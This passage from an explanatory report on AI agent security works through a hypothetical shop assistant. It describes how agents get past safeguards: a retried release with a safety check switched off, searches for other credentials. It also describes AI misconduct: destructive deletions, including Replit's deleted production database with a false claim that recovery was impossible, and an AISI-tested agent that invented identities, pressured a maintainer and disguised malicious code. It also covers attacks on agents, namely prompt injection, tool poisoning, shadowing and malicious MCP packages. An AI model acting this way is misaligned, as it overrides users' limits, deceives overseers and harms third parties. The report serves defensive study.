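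He adds that vendors usually fix a reported case by blocking the route by which data could leave. That works for a product whose parts they control, but it doesn't help users who combine tools themselves, as MCP encourages. A single MCP server can also supply the whole trifecta. GitHub's server let a model read public issues that anyone could file, read private code, and publish changes where others could see them.

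Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the observation into a design rule. It names three properties:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change something or communicate externally.

Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session. If a task requires all three, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third ingredient because it also covers actions that disclose nothing, such as deleting a file or issuing a refund, so it is a better guide to sabotage and fraud.

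The shop's assistant fails both tests. `read_mail` brings in strangers' text, `query_orders` exposes customers' data, and `send_mail` can send messages to anyone. Removing any one of these tools wouldn't necessarily make the assistant safe, because the tools don't correspond one-to-one with these properties.

| Tool removed | What the shop loses | What an outsider's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
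| `send_mail` | Automatic replies: a staff member has to send each one, and none go out overnight | Put false statements in a draft, or leak data if the staff member's screen loads a link or image from it |
| `query_orders` | Answers to questions about a particular order, such as where 4417 is | Send the contents of the support inbox to an outsider |
| `read_mail` | Handling of the inbox: staff have to read each email and pass on the question | Redirect the model from a field in an order, or from an email that a staff member pastes in |

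Removing `query_orders` is the weakest choice, because the inbox also contains private data. `read_mail` alone supplies two of Willison's ingredients, and `send_mail` supplies the third. To remove property B, the developers would also have to limit `read_mail` to the message the assistant is answering. Even then, an injected email could lead the assistant to send fraudulent messages in the shop's name. Meta says that an injection has no meaningful impact on an agent without access to sensitive data or systems, but this is true here only if the shop counts its mail account as a sensitive system.

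Meta applies the same choices to an imaginary email assistant. One version reads mail only from trusted senders, which suits a person with a few close friends but not a shop whose customers are mostly strangers. Another sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. This is probably the best option for the shop, since the assistant can still read mail and look things up, which take most of the time. Staff still have to check the drafts, and on a busy day they may stop reading them properly. Meta notes that a compliant design can fail, for example, when a user blindly confirms a warning.

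An agent may also change its properties during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web with no access to internal systems, then loses its ability to communicate before it gains that access. It must not switch back, because the web text is still in the model's context. This does little for the shop, which has to write back to the customer after looking up the order.

The main strength of the Rule of Two is that it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If `send_mail` is missing, the model can't call it, whatever instructions an email contains. The main drawback is that people buy agents for the combination the rule forbids. SC Media, in an article written from a security vendor's point of view, calls the risk "the architectural cost of usefulness" and says that companies have seen trial projects fail because the agents were too restricted. Meta concedes that some popular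 uses, such as agents that work unsupervised in the background, are hard to fit into the rule.

### How often do injections work?

Without a monitor, a developer who keeps all three tools is relying on the model to ignore the attacker. AgentDojo, a benchmark released in 2024, set a pattern for measuring how well models do this. It gives an agent a task from the user and simulated tools for work such as handling mail, banking and booking travel, and it plants an attacker's instruction in the data that one of the tools returns. After the run, ordinary code inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. AgentDojo reports it alongside the share of user tasks completed, because an agent that refused to open any mail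 would avoid every attack planted there but fail any task that required reading it.

AgentDojo's 2024 scores are out of date because they describe models that vendors have since replaced. Newer tests such as *AgentRedBench* (2026), which attacks agents connected to online business software, cite it as earlier work. A test with a fixed list of attacks also tends to make systems look safer than they are, since a real attacker who fails will try something else. SC Media reports that Nasr and colleagues studied twelve proposed defences, and human attackers who could adapt got past all of them.

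Vendors published the following rates in 2026, apart from the last row, which comes from a separate benchmark called LivePI.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, July | 0.2% at one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% at one attempt, 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacker, coding tasks, May | 7.03% per attempt without safeguards, 2.09% with them |
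| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | OpenAI's indirect attacks, August | 3.77%, 3.32%, 2.94% on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent that controls a screen, February | 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th without safeguards, 57.1% by the 200th with them |
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro | LivePI, May | 10.7%, 27.2%, 29.6% |

The first row comes from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the test report that Anthropic published with the model. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reports that Anthropic developed the benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes that test AI. It covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and screen control, with 1,130 attacks chosen because they work in many settings. It replaced an older benchmark because Claude models had become too good at that one for the results to mean much.

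VentureBeat reported the coding figures for Opus 4.8, and an earlier VentureBeat article covered Opus 4.6. In those rows, "safeguards" means protections that Anthropic adds around the model, so the figures without safeguards are the closest to those for a model with no monitor. The other rows don't separate the model from its protections as clearly and may make the bare model look better than it is. The GPT-5.6 rates come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), which also reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat. On these figures, indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often. The LivePI results come from *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a table on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark scores, and deserve less weight than results with a full account of the method.

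This table is a poor basis for ranking the vendors, because each row uses different attacks. Opus 4.8 gave in to 0.5% of single attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark and to 7.03% when an automated attacker could adapt to it. The tasks differed too, but this fourteenfold gap is larger than most gaps between models. The environment also matters. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but did very badly when it controlled a screen.

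Repeated attempts help the attacker, but less than they would if the attempts were independent. If they were, and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For Opus 5, with p = 0.2% and n = 15, this formula gives about 3.0%, but the measured rate was 2.0%. For Opus 4.8, it gives 7.2%, but the measured rate was 5.5%. The likely reason is that attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so an attacker who has failed ten times is probably facing a scenario where the model is robust.

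Models have nonetheless become better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported in late 2025 that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time within 100, while the rate for some competitors reached 92%. By July 2026, the same outlet's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios.

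Zero out of 129 is an excellent result, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% (at the 95% confidence level) if the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet. Real attacks won't be a random sample, because attackers look for scenarios that the testers left out. The test also used Anthropic's own browser software, so the same model might do worse in the shop's assistant.

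Even a 0.2% success rate matters to the shop, because a thousand different hostile emails would produce about two successes, and sending them costs almost nothing. Willison wrote in 2025 that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying until something works. Gavish (2026) makes a similar point from the vendor's side in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, saying that a team can't solve this problem once and move on.

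### What attackers are doing on the web

Laboratory success rates don't measure how many people are attempting injections. In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a study of injections on public web pages. The researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that stores two to three billion pages a month, for phrases that injections commonly contain. Most of the matches were harmless, largely because articles about prompt injection quote examples. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it belonged to the page around it, and people checked the results.

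Much of what remained was pranks or marketing. Some site owners told visiting models to change their tone, and others told them to recommend the owner's business. Some wanted to keep AI agents away, and one site lured them to a page that never finished loading. A few pages contained instructions meant to steal data, and several contained commands that would delete the files on a user's machine. Google judged most of these to be crude experiments or pranks and saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

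The researchers repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* cited this growth and a report from the same week by the security company Forcepoint as evidence that such traps are spreading.

Google didn't publish the number of pages behind the 32% rise, so it could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Two points in time are weak evidence of a trend, and some of the new pages may belong to curious people testing an idea they had read about. But a search for familiar phrases will miss attackers who avoid them, which makes the sample look cruder than the full population. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email, the channel an attacker would use against the shop.

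The study's main limitation is that it counts only attempts. An injected page harms someone only if an agent visits it, the model follows the text, and the agent has a tool that can do what the text asks. Google observed none of these steps. The number of injected pages could therefore rise by 32% while successful attacks fell, for instance because the models had improved. It could also stay flat while a single well-made page did serious damage.

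After Google's study appeared, SC Media described the threat as mostly theoretical because the best-known cases were researchers' demonstrations. That may be right, but successful attacks are easy to overlook. The shop's staff member saw a positive report about answered mail, and ShadowLeak could have left no trace in an employer's logs. Counting the successes would require records of what agents read and which calls they made next.

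## What can go wrong in the tools and in the credentials they use?

An attacker who emails the shop has to wait until the assistant opens the message, but the operator of an MCP server can reach the model sooner, because the host gives the model the server's tool descriptions before the model starts work. The shop also gives its tools credentials, so anyone who controls a tool or steals its credential can reach the shop's systems even while the model behaves normally.

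### Hostile descriptions

The model reads every tool's description before it makes its first call. A dialog that asks the user to confirm each call therefore can't keep a harmful description from reaching the model, though it can stop a harmful call.

The security company Invariant Labs introduced the term tool poisoning in April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes how the company's researchers built a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions to read private files, pass their contents along in a spare argument and not tell the user. The researchers connected the tool to Cursor, a popular programming agent, and asked for a sum. The agent read a private login key and a file that typically holds credentials for other MCP servers, and sent both to the tool's server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog didn't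 show the full arguments, so the stolen key wasn't visible.

Invariant Labs treats tool poisoning as a special form of indirect prompt injection. A poisoned tool description lasts longer than a hostile email because it is present in every conversation for as long as the server stays connected. It is also harder to filter because legitimate tool descriptions, unlike customers' emails, are supposed to contain instructions on how the assistant should use its tools, such as "Pass the order number, not the customer's name."

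Some clients ask the user to approve a server's tools at installation. The server can later change the tools' descriptions, which Invariant Labs calls a *rug pull*. Even a user who read the original descriptions carefully is unprotected unless the client detects the change.

In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to two servers. A trusted server offered a tool for sending email, and a malicious one offered the adding tool, whose description now included a false claim about how the email tool worked. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. Invariant Labs calls this *shadowing*. The adding tool never had to run, so the agent's log showed only calls to the trusted email tool, in which only the recipient argument was wrong.

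This could happen to the shop if it connected a currency converter from an unknown supplier alongside its mail provider's server. MCP keeps the two servers apart, but the model reads both servers' tool descriptions together. A developer who checks only what the converter itself can do might never check how it affects `send_mail`. Willison connects these attacks to the confused deputy problem, since the agent uses the user's authority on behalf of whoever wrote the most convincing text.

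Invariant Labs, which sells protection against such attacks, published demonstrations without a success rate, so its experiments show that the attack worked on one widely used agent in early 2025 but not how often it would work on a current model.

### Honest descriptions, hostile code

A malicious supplier can also write an accurate description of a tool and put the harm in its code. The model has good reason to choose the tool and passes it sensible arguments. The code then performs the described function and a harmful action as well. A more cautious model wouldn't help, because the model never receives the code.

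Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' applications, has an MCP server called `postmark-mcp`. Somebody copied its code and published it under the same name on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. The copy worked as advertised up to version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an outside address, according to Koi, the security company that discovered it. Postmark confirmed that it had nothing to do with the package and hadn't published its MCP server on npm before the incident. The public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), also dates the malicious behaviour to version 1.0.16.

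If the shop's assistant had used this package, the model would have written a `send_mail` call with the customer's address, a subject and a reply, and the tool would have added the extra recipient after receiving the call. A monitor that examined only the call would have detected nothing wrong.

The number of victims is much less certain. Koi estimates that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. It assumes that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and admits that the estimate is guesswork. *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), from Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, reports 1,643 downloads in total and dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, users had two days to come to trust the package through its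 fifteen harmless versions, not the months that Koi's account suggests. Automated downloads also inflate the count, so 300 organisations is probably too high.

The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him. This prevented new installations, but copies already installed kept forwarding mail until users removed them.

### Can scanners find malicious tools?

In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing software could detect hostile code in tools. They had coding models write 100 tools for each of 13 harmful behaviours, including sending local files to an outsider, misusing credentials, inserting false records into an agent's memory, deleting files and tying up the processor. A checking program ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake data, and kept it only if the harm occurred and the code's structure differed enough from that of the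 tools already accepted.

The researchers generated 1,300 small tools that performed only harmful actions. They also collected 10,573 real tools from three public directories and inserted one harmful function into each of 5,727 of them. They ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and all 130 performed the harmful action while still doing their advertised job. The 4,846 unaltered tools, from 1,147 code repositories, served as harmless examples.

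GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro all wrote working malicious tools despite their safety training, at an average cost of two to three cents each.

Hu and colleagues tested six scanners and a combination that flagged a tool if any of the six did. The table below averages the separate rates they published for each behaviour and each category of tool. The miss rate is the share of malicious tools that a scanner failed to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless repositories that it flagged.

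| Scanner | How it works | Miss rate, standalone tools | Miss rate, altered real tools | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Runs many antivirus programs | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Bandit | Looks for insecure patterns in Python code | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | Looks for suspicious code patterns | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | Has a language model analyse code and descriptions | 59% | 63% | 38% |
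| Cisco MCP Scanner | Has a language model analyse code and descriptions | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | Has a language model analyse code and descriptions | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| All six combined | Flags a tool if any scanner does | 26% | 8% | 66% |

VirusTotal's result is unsurprising, since antivirus programs mostly recognise known malware and these tools were new. The combined scanner's 8% overstates how well it detects malicious code. It also flagged two thirds of the harmless repositories (last column), so it would have flagged many of the altered tools even without the malicious code. Two of the researchers inspected 200 of the supposedly harmless tools it had flagged and found nothing malicious.

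The paper also reports 81.4% accuracy for the combined scanner. But malicious tools made up 86% of the test collection, so a program that flagged every tool would have been more accurate.

Detection depended heavily on the kind of harm. Together, the six scanners missed at most 5% of the standalone tools that sent data to an outside server, downloaded a program or misused a credential. They missed 67% of those that saved private data to a local file for later collection, and 85% of those that tied up a graphics processor. Legitimate tools also save files and run heavy computations, so a scanner can detect whether such code is malicious only by comparing it with what the tool is supposed to do. Hu and colleagues recommend this comparison as the next step.

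### How many public tools are hostile?

The largest measurements cover *skills*, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when it needs them. Like MCP servers, skills let a stranger supply both the text a model reads and the code a computer runs.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. The researchers analysed 31,132 of them, partly with a language model, after removing duplicates, very short entries, non-English skills and those whose repositories no longer existed. They found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills, according to the summary in *SkillProbe* (2026), and skills that included scripts were about twice as likely to have one. Only 5.2% had a high-severity finding. The true share may be higher, because 7,353 skills in the first crawl had disappeared, and marketplaces probably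 remove malicious skills more often than harmless ones.

A skill may be vulnerable because its author made an honest mistake. To find malicious skills, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started with 98,380 skills and confirmed from their behaviour that 157 (0.16%) were malicious. One actor, who used templates to impersonate known brands, accounted for 54.1% of the malicious activity. The marketplaces removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

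The 0.16% is a minimum, since a skill that behaved well during the test wouldn't have counted. It is also an average over registries that differ a great deal. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a report by Cisco that attackers had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, an open registry, roughly 20% of everything there. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed only 76 in a past copy of ClawHub, but there wasn't time to check everything its scanner had flagged. It counts republished copies separately and predicts that the figure will go out of date quickly, because attackers often upload many malicious skills at once. Counts like these depend heavily on the week of the scan and on how many of its results people check by hand. *Context Matters* (2026) warns that a high share of flagged skills can mean either many malicious skills or many false alarms.

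The MalTool results suggest how serious the false alarms could be. Suppose a marketplace offers 100,000 tools, 160 of them malicious, and the scanners perform as they did in that test. All six together would catch between 119 and 148 of the malicious tools but also flag about 65,500 harmless ones. Cisco's scanner alone would catch only 48 to 59, but it would raise only about 600 false alarms, so a small team could at least read through the list. These figures are rough because real malicious tools will differ from the generated ones.

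*SkillProbe* describes how ClawHub now scans skills after publication with VirusTotal and a code analyser that uses a language model. Hu and colleagues' evidence suggests that VirusTotal will help little against newly written code. Anyone who installs a skill before the scan finishes gets no benefit from either tool.

### Twelve orders or 200,000

Suppose the shop also puts an assistant on its website, where customers sign in to ask about their orders. The order table has 200,000 rows, and the customer who is chatting has placed 12 orders.

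The quickest way to build this is to reuse `query_orders` unchanged. It logs in with a *service account*, which belongs to the application and can read the whole table. The developers can instruct the model to look up only the current customer's orders, but Pedro and colleagues' attacks bypassed such restrictions every time. Alternatively, the tool can use the signed-in customer's own rights. The application passes on proof of the customer's login, and the order system returns only that customer's rows, even if the model requests someone else's order.

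| What goes wrong | With the service account | With the customer's own rights |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text redirects the model | Up to 200,000 orders exposed | Up to 12 |
| The tool's code is hostile | 200,000 | 12 for this customer, plus the orders of everyone else who uses the tool |
| A thief steals the credential | 200,000, until somebody revokes it | 12, until the login expires |

The service account exposes nearly 17,000 times as many orders. A redirected model probably wouldn't fetch them all in one run, because the tool returns one order per call. LangChain's default limit is 9,999 steps, and each round of calling the model and running the tool takes two steps. At one tool call per round, the model could fetch about 5,000 orders, or 2.5% of the table, but an attacker can start another run.

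The order system has to take the customer's identity from the login. If the developers instead add a `customer_id` argument and let the model fill it in, an attacker who can influence the model can get it to enter another customer's ID, and the limit of 12 no longer applies.

Limiting the shop's original assistant to its user's rights reduces the risk much less. A support worker is allowed to look up any of the 200,000 orders, so an assistant with that worker's rights can do the same after reading a hostile email. Under NVIDIA's stricter rule, the customer's email would also lower the assistant's access, bringing the number of orders it can look up back down to 12. But this would hinder a worker who needs to compare two customers' orders.

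Even with the narrowest of these limits, 12 orders still contain a name, an address and a purchase history.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

A supplier that stores credentials for many customers is an attractive target. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many of its customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. The connection used *OAuth tokens*, strings that let one service access an account on another without the account's password.

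In August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from Salesforce accounts. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* describes what Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, found about the earlier steps. Between March and June, the attacker had access to the GitHub account where Salesloft kept its code. The attacker then got into Drift's systems on Amazon Web Services and took the tokens that Drift held for its customers.

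The copying ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's account of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attacker counted the records in each account, exported large numbers of them, then searched the exports for passwords and keys to other systems. Support records are a good place to look because customers sometimes paste passwords into requests for help. Tokens for a separate email connection also gave the attacker access to a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

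According to CyberScoop, Larsen said Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, meaning those that might have lost data. The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had publicly confirmed by September that they were affected.

Neither Google nor Salesloft describes the attacker deceiving the chatbot's model. The attacker did not need to, because Salesforce accepted the stolen tokens directly. The requests never passed through the chatbot, so neither a filter on its input nor a monitor on its tool calls would have detected them. The evidence was in Salesforce's logs, which survived even though the attacker deleted the export jobs.

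Krebs on Security (2025) adds that Salesloft's first notice, on 20 August, asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't say that anyone had stolen tokens. Google's warning came six days later. Reconnecting cancelled the old tokens but didn't invalidate passwords the thief had already found in the exported records.

### What the usual precautions leave open

*Least privilege* means giving each tool only the access its job requires. `query_orders` should be able to read orders but not change them, and `send_mail` shouldn't be able to read the database. The principle also applies to the computer a tool runs on. Hu and colleagues point out that an installed tool inherits the agent's access to local files, which often include passwords and keys. A currency converter can't steal them if it runs in a closed environment without access to those files.

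Least privilege can't remove the access that a tool needs for its job. The fake Postmark package needed permission to send email and handle the contents of each message, and it used only that permission to steal the messages. The Drift chatbot's customers could have reduced the loss by limiting which records it could read, but the chatbot needed access to some sales records to be useful.

A *short-lived token* stops working after a set time, perhaps 15 minutes, so somebody who later finds it in an old log or backup can't use it. Larsen and colleagues advise Salesforce customers to set session timeouts for this reason, and Salesloft shortened sessions on its internal systems after the theft. But OAuth often pairs a short-lived access token with a longer-lived *refresh token*, which a service uses to obtain new access tokens without involving the user. Drift's connections had both. A thief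 who takes the refresh token can keep renewing access until somebody revokes it. Fifteen minutes can also be enough to steal a lot of data, since one of the queries that Google published was for 10,000 support cases at once.

*Pinning* protects against changes made after the user approves a tool. At approval, the client computes a *hash* of the tool's definition, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does, and it blocks the tool if the fingerprint no longer matches. Invariant Labs recommends pinning both the tool definitions and the server version. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, present a scanner that can compare a server's tools with an approved baseline. It can also search descriptions for signs of poisoning or shadowing without running any tool. In their test, it found 40 of 42 planted weaknesses and raised six false alarms. The test had only 22 samples, which the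 researchers assembled themselves, and only three involved attacks of this kind on MCP tools.

Pinning a tool's description doesn't pin the code behind it. Koi reports that version 1.0.16 of `postmark-mcp` changed nothing except the added line, so its descriptions would still have matched their old fingerprints. Pinning the package to version 1.0.15 would have protected existing users, but a new user who pinned 1.0.16 would have kept the malicious version. A client can't pin a remote server's code at all, because the operator can replace it at any time without changing the description. Pinned versions also miss security fixes, so an organization that pins its tools needs someone to review and approve updates.

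*Server-side validation* means that the system receiving a request checks it independently of the model and the tool. The order system checks that the order belongs to the signed-in customer, and the mail service checks that the recipient is on the shop's approved list. The receiving system can also check where a request came from. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of internet addresses, while some of the thief's requests came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. A service that rejected unlisted addresses would have refused those requests despite their valid tokens. Postmark now lets its customers restrict mail sending in this way.

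An address check fails if the attacker can send requests from the supplier's own systems, and the Drift attacker had reached those systems. Other checks fail when a request is valid but unwanted. If a customer has 12 orders and an injected instruction leads the model to cancel all of them, the order system will confirm that the customer owns each one. A policy engine is used to write rules that also take into account what the user asked for.

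Where the check runs also matters. If the shop had relied on the fake Postmark server to validate recipients, the developer who added the blind copy would also have controlled the check. The real mail service received every message with the extra recipient listed, and could have rejected those messages if the shop had given it a list of permitted addresses.

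## What do models do without permission when nobody attacks them?

The shop's assistant can promise forty customers an unapproved refund even if every email is honest and every tool works as described. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. In March 2026 it drew on that log to explain a new monitor for Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

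- Overeager behaviour: the agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve.
- Honest mistakes: the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
- Prompt injection: an outsider's planted text redirects the agent.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own.

Unlike prompt injection, overeager behaviour and honest mistakes don't require an attacker. Anthropic tuned its monitor to catch both because it had specific examples of each from internal testing.

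### The same call from four causes

Suppose the shop's assistant emits this call while it works through the complaints:

```json
{
  "name": "send_mail",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "customer@example.com",
    "body": "We will refund order 4417 in full."
  }
}
```

An overeager model might send this call because the staff member wanted the complaint closed and a refund would close it. A model could also make an honest mistake, misreading the order record and concluding that the parcel never arrived. The customer's email might contain an injected instruction to promise refunds. Training might also have left the model with a goal of its own, such as getting good ratings from customers whatever that costs the shop. The call would be the same in all four cases, so a monitor that examined only the call couldn't identify the cause.

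The monitor in Anthropic's defence should block the action whatever the cause, but the shop still needs to know the cause to prevent the next incident. Clearer order records would help a model that misread them, and a written limit on refunds would help an overeager one. Neither would reliably stop an injection or a model with its own goal.

### Where the user's permission ended

Anthropic adapted five examples from its log. In the first, a *branch* means a separate line of work on a program, and a remote branch is one stored on a shared server.

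| Request or situation | What the agent did | What nobody had authorised |
|---|---|---|
| A user asked it to "clean up old branches" | Listed the remote branches, selected some by a pattern and issued a delete command | Deleting remote branches, since the user may have meant only local ones |
| A task stopped at an authentication error | Searched settings and configuration files for other access tokens | Using credentials that may have been issued for another task |
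| A user said "cancel my job" | Chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | Deleting that job, which might have been somebody else's |
| The agent wanted to share a script for debugging | Wrote a command to post it on an outside service | Sending possibly confidential code outside the company |
| A safety check stopped the release of new software | Tried again with the check switched off | Skipping the check |

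The requests about branches and jobs did authorise a deletion, but they didn't specify what to delete. The agent guessed when it could have asked. If it was convinced that the job belonged to the user, the guess was closer to an honest mistake than to overeagerness, but we can't tell from the log entry which it was. The authentication error is a clearer case, because the system had refused the agent's credential and nobody had told the agent to look for another.

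Anthropic's monitor treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It also treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. The log includes cases of models breaking these rules in real work, but Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it reviewed to find them.

### How often does it happen?

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures overeager actions on harmless tasks. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the live system's credentials. Three of the four coding agents in this example deleted the backup. In each scenario, ordinary code, not a model, checks whether the agent took an overeager action.

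The researchers ran 76 scenarios in two versions, differing only in whether they included a passage stating what the agent was allowed to touch. With Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6, removing that passage raised the share of runs with an overeager action from 0.0% to 17.1%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. Written limits, which did little against Pedro and colleagues' attackers, seem to help when nobody is trying to get around them. But the researchers had selected these 76 scenarios by hand. When they varied other features of the scenarios at the same time, the 17.1-point difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points.

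On the main set of 500 scenarios, the software around the model mattered more than the model itself. Sonnet 4.6 took overeager actions in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but only 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source agent that tends to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks, although Qu and colleagues excluded its runs that timed out, which may have inflated its completion rate. They tested the agents with permission checks disabled, so 27.7% isn't the rate for a user who reviews each command. That figure is also somewhat too high, because when a person re-examined a sample of runs, about a quarter of those flagged as overeager turned out not to be.

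In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tried to make the test harder to recognise as a test. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a second model continue each one by simulating the user and the tool results. They tested three models in three situations, for a total of 900 runs.

| Situation | What counted as overeager | Runs in which it happened |
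|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions, such as why a program is slow | Editing files | 6% to 31%, highest for Kimi K3 |
| The agent's credential fails and a colleague's is within reach | Using the colleague's | 1% to 6%, highest for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| A file that the task requires changing is locked | Unlocking it or getting around the lock | 87% to 94%, highest for GPT-5.6 Terra |

The credential figures are probably too low, because in some runs the agent never found the colleague's credential. In one run where it did, DeepSeek V4 Pro used the colleague's account to open a request to merge code. The simulated user objected and asked whether the agent could close the request. The agent logged in as the colleague again to close it.

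The figures for locked files are less alarming than they look, because a programmer who finds a locked file may reasonably assume that somebody set the permissions wrong, and because most of these runs did little damage. About seven in ten runs across all three situations got the lowest possible score on a separate ten-point scale of overeagerness.

### The Replit deletion

The best-known case outside the laboratory happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with an AI agent from the programming platform Replit. The agent deleted the app's production database, which held the live data.

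In a post of 20 July that NDTV reproduces, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. He promised a refund and an investigation, and said Replit had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically. He also said Replit had backups that could restore a project with one click.

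The other details come mainly from Lemkin and his company, SaaStr. SaaStr says that the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. It also says that the agent kept changing code during a freeze despite eleven warnings in capital letters, and falsely claimed that the data couldn't be recovered. Masad acknowledged complaints about the code freeze but didn't confirm in his post what the agent had been told. Lemkin got the data back (Fortune, 2025). The Stack criticized him for being too quick to believe the agent about the missing backups.

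When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. Many reports repeated this explanation, but a model's explanation of its own action is also generated text, and may have little to do with what produced the call. The account of the setup is more useful. According to SaaStr, development and production shared a single database, which the company hadn't realised. If the agent took the live data for test data, it would have made the same honest mistake as its user. If it had the freeze instructions in its context and ran the command anyway, it was at least overeager. Its false claim about recovery wasn't necessarily a cover-up, since SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

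Separating the databases protects the live data whether the agent was mistaken or overeager.

### 122 runs on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded much more serious behaviour a year later. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test on two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where an agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

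On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor. One of the agents had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and then reviewed all 122 runs. It found a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, in ten of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
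|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. These percentages are less reliable than they look, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent and the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used. The other five models averaged about nine runs each, too few to show that they wouldn't do the same.

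In the most serious run, Mythos 5 researched the open-source project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the malicious code. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, the agent appeared to have mistaken the project for one connected to the task.

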